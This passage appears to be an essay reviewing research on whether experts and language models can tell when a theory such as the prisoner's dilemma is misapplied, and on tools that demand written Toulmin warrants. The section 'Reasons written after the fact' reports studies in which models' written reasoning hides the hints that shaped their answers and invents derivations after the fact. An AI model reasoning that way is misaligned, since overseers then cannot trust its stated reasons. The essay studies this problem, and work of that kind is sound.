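Discussion didn't increase agreement with the other pair overall. Agreement rose only when the researcher was strongly confident, and that finding is based on 65 comparisons. For most of these proposals, one researcher's opinion was almost no help in predicting another's.

The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. This leaves 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures are for unusually clear cases, and agreement would be much lower on ordinary ones.

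The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst matched them about 41% of the time. The margin of error for each model is roughly 10 percentage points, so most models can't be distinguished from guessing or from one another. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which suggests something about the other 18 pairs led it to wrong answers.

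The question itself probably caused the models' errors. The instructions told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A judge with this bias would be bad at catching misapplied theory, because a wrong theory can answer the question very directly, as the prisoner's dilemma did for the manager.

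Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, even though the order in which a judge reads the analyses can't affect whether a theory fits a case.

Still, the labels are the preferences of ten people, not facts about which projects would succeed, so a model that disagreed with them could be right. To find out, a researcher would have to carry out the projects.

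### How far to trust an expert

Experts who disagree may be judging different things. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of their disagreements. Differing expectations, such as how well a technique would work, accounted for 23%, and differences over importance, tractability and novelty for 21%. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, which rereading can fix, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

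Disagreement between schools of thought matters less when reviewers have a narrow question to answer. Psychologists who think moral foundations theory is a poor account of morality can still see that a medical report of a broken collarbone takes no moral stance toward suffering, so the theory's "care" label doesn't fit. But if someone asks them whether an analysis is good, their answer will mix their opinion of the theory with their opinion of its use. Pita's grain calibration, which breaks a construct into separate questions, reduces this problem by asking only about the text.

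Experts may also be too easy on ideas like their own. The scientists in the hypothesis study were more willing to pursue AI hypotheses that resembled theirs, and rated them as less novel but more feasible and probable. This could be good judgment, since they had studied the puzzle and may have had reasons for their own hypothesis that the model lacked. But a reviewer with the same tendency could give a favourite theory less scrutiny. For example, a game theorist who has spent years on the prisoner's dilemma may be quick to agree that a situation is one.

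Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. An expert's recommendation can therefore reflect something other than the quality of the idea, which is a good reason to ask experts for their rating of the idea and their recommendation separately.

Expert review takes too much time to use often. In *TASTE*, each researcher spent 90 minutes rating the proposals for five questions and 60 minutes discussing them. With four researchers on each of 45 questions, the total was 90 hours, or 40 minutes of expert time per proposal. Each researcher still had only about ten minutes per proposal, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this kind of setup allowed a considered opinion. Forty minutes is reasonable for a proposal that could take up months of someone's work, but far too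 long for every question that a manager types into a chatbot.

The most awkward problem is finding someone who knows both the case and the theory. The manager knows that a lone withholder gets 3, and why, but may not know what that implies. A game theorist would know, but can't tell whether the figure is realistic for these departments. The same problem arises when an article about literature borrows from physics or a political scientist borrows from psychology. Weisberg's results suggest that knowing a little about the borrowed field isn't enough.

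Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 73% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right a little over 80% of the time. But three managers who have never studied game theory may all accept the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason, and then the second and third opinions add nothing. Panels of automated judges, like the one that grades BullshitBench, can have the same problem. For the data-sharing case, one manager and one game theorist would be a better panel than three managers or three game theorists.

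A direct test of expert review would ask specialists to grade how a theory is used. MoReBench is only a partial test, because experts wrote its criteria but an automated judge applied them. An experimenter could write pairs of analyses that differ only in whether the theory fits, and show them to people who know the theory, the case, or both. Their error rates would show which kind of knowledge matters most, and whether a theory specialist and a case specialist together can replace the rare person who knows both.

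## Requiring a written warrant

One remedy for a missing warrant is to require the model or its user to write out why a theory applies to a case before anyone accepts that it does. Several researchers have built tools around Toulmin's parts of an argument that do something like this, but none of them measured whether the tools catch misapplied theories.

### The form for the two departments

Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, turn Toulmin's layout into a formal logic. They treat a warrant as a list of conditions with a conclusion, so an argument is well formed only if its grounds supply every condition. Here is the form for the model's answer about data sharing:

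| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The departments are in a prisoner's dilemma. |
| Qualifier | Certainly |
| Grounds | A lone withholder gets 3, two sharers get 4 each, two withholders get 2 each, and a lone sharer gets 0. |
| Warrant | A two-player choice is a prisoner's dilemma if a lone refuser gets the most, followed by mutual cooperators, then mutual refusers, then a lone cooperator. |
| Backing | Game theory defines the prisoner's dilemma by this order. |
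| Rebuttal | Unless a lone refuser gets no more than a mutual cooperator. Here 3 is less than 4, so the claim fails. |

The payoffs should fall from left to right, but they run 3, 4, 2, 0. A manager who has never studied game theory can see that this order is wrong.

The manager also has to know that the warrant is valid. Bex and Prakken distinguish an invalid rule from a valid one that doesn't apply to a particular case, as when a law has an exception. The manager can see that the payoff order doesn't apply here by checking the grounds, but has to check the backing to detect an invalid warrant, such as the looser rule that every failure to cooperate is a prisoner's dilemma.

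In this logic, a rebuttal removes the warrant without proving the opposite. A manager who rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model therefore needs a second form to show that the game is a stag hunt.

Strictly, the comparison of 3 with 4 doesn't belong in the rebuttal row, because a definition gives a certain conclusion and Bex and Prakken allow rebuttals only for uncertain ones. They would count it as a condition that the grounds fail to meet. The classification makes no difference to the manager. As with the proof about map colours, the same weakness can be listed in more than one place.

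### Early attempts with prompts

Models have been able to fill in part of this form for some time. In *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication*, Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024) prompted them by adding "According to Toulmin model" after an argument. The model first picks out the claim and the reasons, then receives each reason separately, as "reason, therefore claim", and supplies the warrant. They tested this on public comments about approving a COVID-19 vaccine for children. The most common argument was that the vaccine should not be approved because the disease poses little risk to children, and its warrant was that children don't need the vaccine.

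Two freelancers with graduate-level expertise in composition and rhetoric then judged warrants for 150 pairs of claims and reasons. They accepted 61.7% of GPT-4's warrants, 26.3% of Llama-2-70B's and only 45.7% of the human-written ones. An acceptable warrant had to explain the link, say more than "if the reason, then the claim", and be something that must hold for the claim to follow. It didn't have to be true, and the judge didn't have to believe it, so the false rule about failures to cooperate could pass. GPT-4 was good at connecting a reason to a claim, which is just as useful for defending a wrong claim.

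Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, tried to improve the answers themselves. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model plans its reasoning, with premises and conclusions, but doesn't answer yet.
2. It checks the plan against eight questions based on Toulmin's parts, such as whether evidence supports the premises and whether the logical connections are valid.
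3. If at least seven answers are positive, it goes on. Otherwise it starts again, and after five failures the requirement drops to five positive answers. After ten attempts it goes on regardless.
4. It follows the plan to write the final answer.

The researchers tested five models on 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o grading the answers from 1 to 10. The average score rose from 8.03 to 8.40 for reasoning and from 9.04 to 9.55 for mathematics, or about 5%. These scores don't measure how many answers were correct, and GPT-4o was also one of the models tested. Across 20 problems, a rise of 0.37 totals about seven points, which could come from one or two corrected answers. When the researchers kept the plan but dropped the questions, the two models they tried still improved by about half as much.

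The procedure also has the model answer the questions about its own plan. A model that labels every failure to cooperate a prisoner's dilemma will also label its logic valid. Castagna and colleagues never saw the procedure produce an answer that the model wouldn't sometimes have given without it. So the procedure might help a model that sometimes picks the right game, but probably not one that always picks the wrong one.

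Later researchers worked on the separate skills involved. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) collected about 5,000 annotated questions that challenge an argument's assumptions, and found that 11 models had difficulty producing such questions. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct arguments. These models did better on seven critical-thinking tasks than models without that training.

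### A gain in accuracy

The clearest gain in accuracy comes from using Toulmin's parts in training. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, built a program that labels each sentence of a model's reasoning as a claim, evidence, a warrant and so on. It then computes

score = 0.7*V* + 0.3*C*

where *V* measures how well each sentence's labels match a list of permitted roles, and

*C* = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

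A step from evidence to a claim is a good transition. A step from checking one's own thinking to hedging is a bad one.

A small model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers and length, got 77.9% of the test problems right. Adding the TRACE score to the reward raised this to 84.7%. On science questions it hadn't trained on, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 59.9%.

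The score depends on an argument's structure, though, so a bad argument can still score well. For example, an answer might say, "A lone sharer gets the lowest payoff. So this is a prisoner's dilemma." If the program labels the sentences correctly, both have permitted roles and the only transition is good, so *V* and *C* are both 1 and the answer gets a perfect score without a warrant. Kim and Yang acknowledge that fluent reasoning from a false premise can score well. Their program was also worse at recognising warrants than any of the other seven labels, with an F1 of 0.55, because warrants are often implicit.

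In training, the reward for correct answers presumably kept the model from simply producing well-shaped nonsense. Moral foundations offer no such automatic check.

### GroundWork

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead has a person and a model edit the same argument. The user uploads documents and says what they want to find out. A model extracts the claims, grounds, warrants and other parts of each argument, and links each part to its source passage. In a second pass, it checks the warrants against their claims and grounds. This produces a fixed map of the arguments in the documents.

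The user builds a separate argument on a workbench by copying parts from the map or writing new ones. Each part can connect only to certain others. Backing, for example, can support a warrant but not a claim directly. The user can ask the model for a missing warrant or a rebuttal, but its suggestion doesn't enter the argument until the user accepts it. The user can also set aside a piece of evidence to see whether the claim still has support.

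In one of the paper's three scenarios, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer immunotherapy helps patients when doctors add it to an existing treatment. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and four against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. In the clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone. The step from mice to patients needs a warrant, and none of the six papers states one, so GroundWork marks it as inferred. The researcher then narrows the claim to mice.

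This is very close to misapplied theory, because the mouse results may all be correct and the mistake is to apply them in a context where they don't hold. But the scenario is a demonstration, and Vink and colleagues chose a drug whose trial had already failed, so they knew which step to question.

They also showed the system to four professionals from their own networks: a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. Each session lasted about an hour and consisted of an interview and a guided walkthrough. The participants liked being able to trace claims to their sources and judge parts of an argument separately. The immunologist recognised all the parts of Toulmin's model in scientific papers. The lawyer worried about rigidity, and the analyst thought that letting the system organise documents would mean losing some control.

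These are impressions, as the study had no comparison with an ordinary chatbot and didn't measure whether anyone reached better conclusions. One is a little worrying, because the executive described warrants as inferences from a knowledge base. In Toulmin's scheme a warrant is the rule that permits an inference, and someone who confuses the two may approve a conclusion as its own justification.

Human approval wouldn't necessarily save the manager either. The payoff memo doesn't contain the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, so the model would have to propose it, and the manager would have to recognise a bad one. GroundWork's tool for comparing claims looks more useful here. It lists the evidence in rows and the competing claims in columns, and puts the evidence that best separates the claims first. For the two departments, the result should look like this:

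| Evidence | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| A lone withholder gets less than a mutual sharer (3 and 4) | Against | For |
| Mutual sharing beats mutual withholding (4 and 2) | For | For |
| A lone sharer does worst (0) | For | For |

The second and third rows support the stag hunt as well as they support the prisoner's dilemma. But until somebody thinks of the stag hunt, the rows will make the prisoner's dilemma look well supported to the manager.

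### Odyssey's argument tickets

*ODYSSEY* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes a system for building models of particular domains, such as a retailer or a scientific controversy. The system stores claims with the contexts they came from. Its mathematics comes from sheaf theory, which deals with local pieces of information that must agree where they overlap.

A component named Toulmin writes an "argument ticket" for a claim. Besides the usual parts, the ticket lists the contexts in which the argument applies. To use the claim in a new context, the system needs a declared path from the old context to the new one, and the information has to agree wherever contexts along the path overlap. If the path is missing or the information conflicts, the claim stays in its original context or goes to a person for review. This system comes closer than the other tools to recording where a theory's use is justified.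 But someone has to declare the contexts and paths, and a person who wrongly declared the departments' problem to be a kind of prisoner's dilemma would build the error into the system. Mahadevan says the system's formal guarantees depend on such declarations and don't establish that claims are true.

In the first of two small tests, Mahadevan used this component to produce tickets for seven cases, including claims from company filings and a claim about the undeciphered Indus script. All seven tickets had a claim, grounds, warrant, qualifier and rebuttal, and the system held all seven for review. Mahadevan regards this as the right behaviour, since a complete ticket only makes a claim ready for inspection. But because the system held every ticket, the test doesn't show whether it can distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

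In the second test, three language models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters wrote tickets for the same six claims. The system flagged one claim, about radiometric dating and the extinction of the dinosaurs, whichever model wrote the ticket. Mahadevan concludes that the problem lay in the source material and not in a particular model. That seems reasonable, although the models' input included any warnings the system already had about the source. Neither test measured a gain in accuracy.

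To test these tools directly, an experimenter could give managers a mix of stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas, each with a model's analysis. Some managers would get only the analysis, and others would also get a completed form. The experimenter would then count how many wrong analyses each group accepted. The forms could easily lead managers to accept more of them, since irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices, and an official-looking warrant might do the same.

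### Reasons written after the fact

The main objection to all these tools is that a model can choose its answer first and write the warrant afterwards. For example, it might choose the prisoner's dilemma because the story has two wary parties, then write a paragraph about payoffs, which played no part in the choice.

Experiments show that a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes before its final answer, can omit what influenced that answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers could check whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. The reasoning models often mentioned it less than 20% of the time, a result that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites as part of extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning.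 According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), the models often invented a derivation of the hinted answer instead.

A story that resembles the usual prisoner's dilemma could work like one of these hints. The model would then write its derivation as a warrant for a theory it had already chosen.

Another method is to alter the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model has determined it before writing any reasoning. The experimenters replaced the reasoning with dots or a misleading argument and recorded how often the answer changed. A researcher could do the same with the warrant form. If a model names the same game whether the form contains a comparison of payoffs or a row of dots, it didn't need the comparison to choose the game.

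A model's written reasoning sometimes reflects how it reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, and that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. But people rely on written reasoning too readily. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that about 21.7% used it to explain the model's behaviour in ways that depend on the reasoning being faithful.

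### Checking a warrant whatever caused it

A defender of written warrants can reply that a warrant's origin doesn't matter. A student's proof can be valid even if the student guessed the answer before finding it. In the same way, 3 is less than 4 however the model came to write it down. The form presents the warrant as a public argument, which anyone can check without knowing what went on inside the model.

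This reply succeeds for the data-sharing case. A model that chose the wrong game because of the story could complete the form only by misstating the definition, the payoffs or the comparison, and a careful reader could find the misstatement.

Even here, a good form is evidence about only one answer. A model that picks the game from the story and writes the form afterwards will be right whenever the story and the payoffs happen to agree. A manager who stops checking after ten correct forms may then accept a wrong answer on the eleventh. How the model produced its answers does matter for predicting how it will do on new cases.

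The reply fails when a theory's conditions are vague or disputed. For example, a model could write that the injury report recording a patient's "severe pain" expresses "care" because drawing attention to suffering expresses moral concern for it. One reader might object that recording pain isn't taking a stance on it, while another might say that recording it carefully is already a way of caring. Both have read the same warrant, and there is no pair of numbers to settle their disagreement.

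The judges in Gupta and colleagues' study had this trouble even though they didn't have to decide whether a warrant was true. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.18 for the human-written warrants, 0.24 for GPT-4's and 0.31 for Llama's.

Asking for more justification may not help. Bex and Prakken quote Toulmin's point that if people challenged every warrant, and then the warrant for that warrant, an argument could scarcely begin. Game theorists can stop at a shared definition, but psychologists who disagree about what counts as care may disagree just as much about the next warrant.

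When readers can't tell whether a justification is good, they tend to trust whoever gave it. They assume that an experienced coder considered the text and reported an honest judgment. For a model, that assumption holds only if its stated reasons produced its answer, and the experiments with hints give little reason to think they did. So the defence that a justification's origins don't matter is weakest in the fields where justifications are hardest to judge.

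Fixing the conditions before the model is given the case would help somewhat, as grain calibration does when a researcher splits a construct into clauses in advance. Other researchers may still reject the conditions, but the model can't adjust them to fit its answer. A reader could also ask for a second form that defends the opposite claim. If the two forms are equally convincing, the theory as stated doesn't decide the case, and the model's first answer was overconfident.
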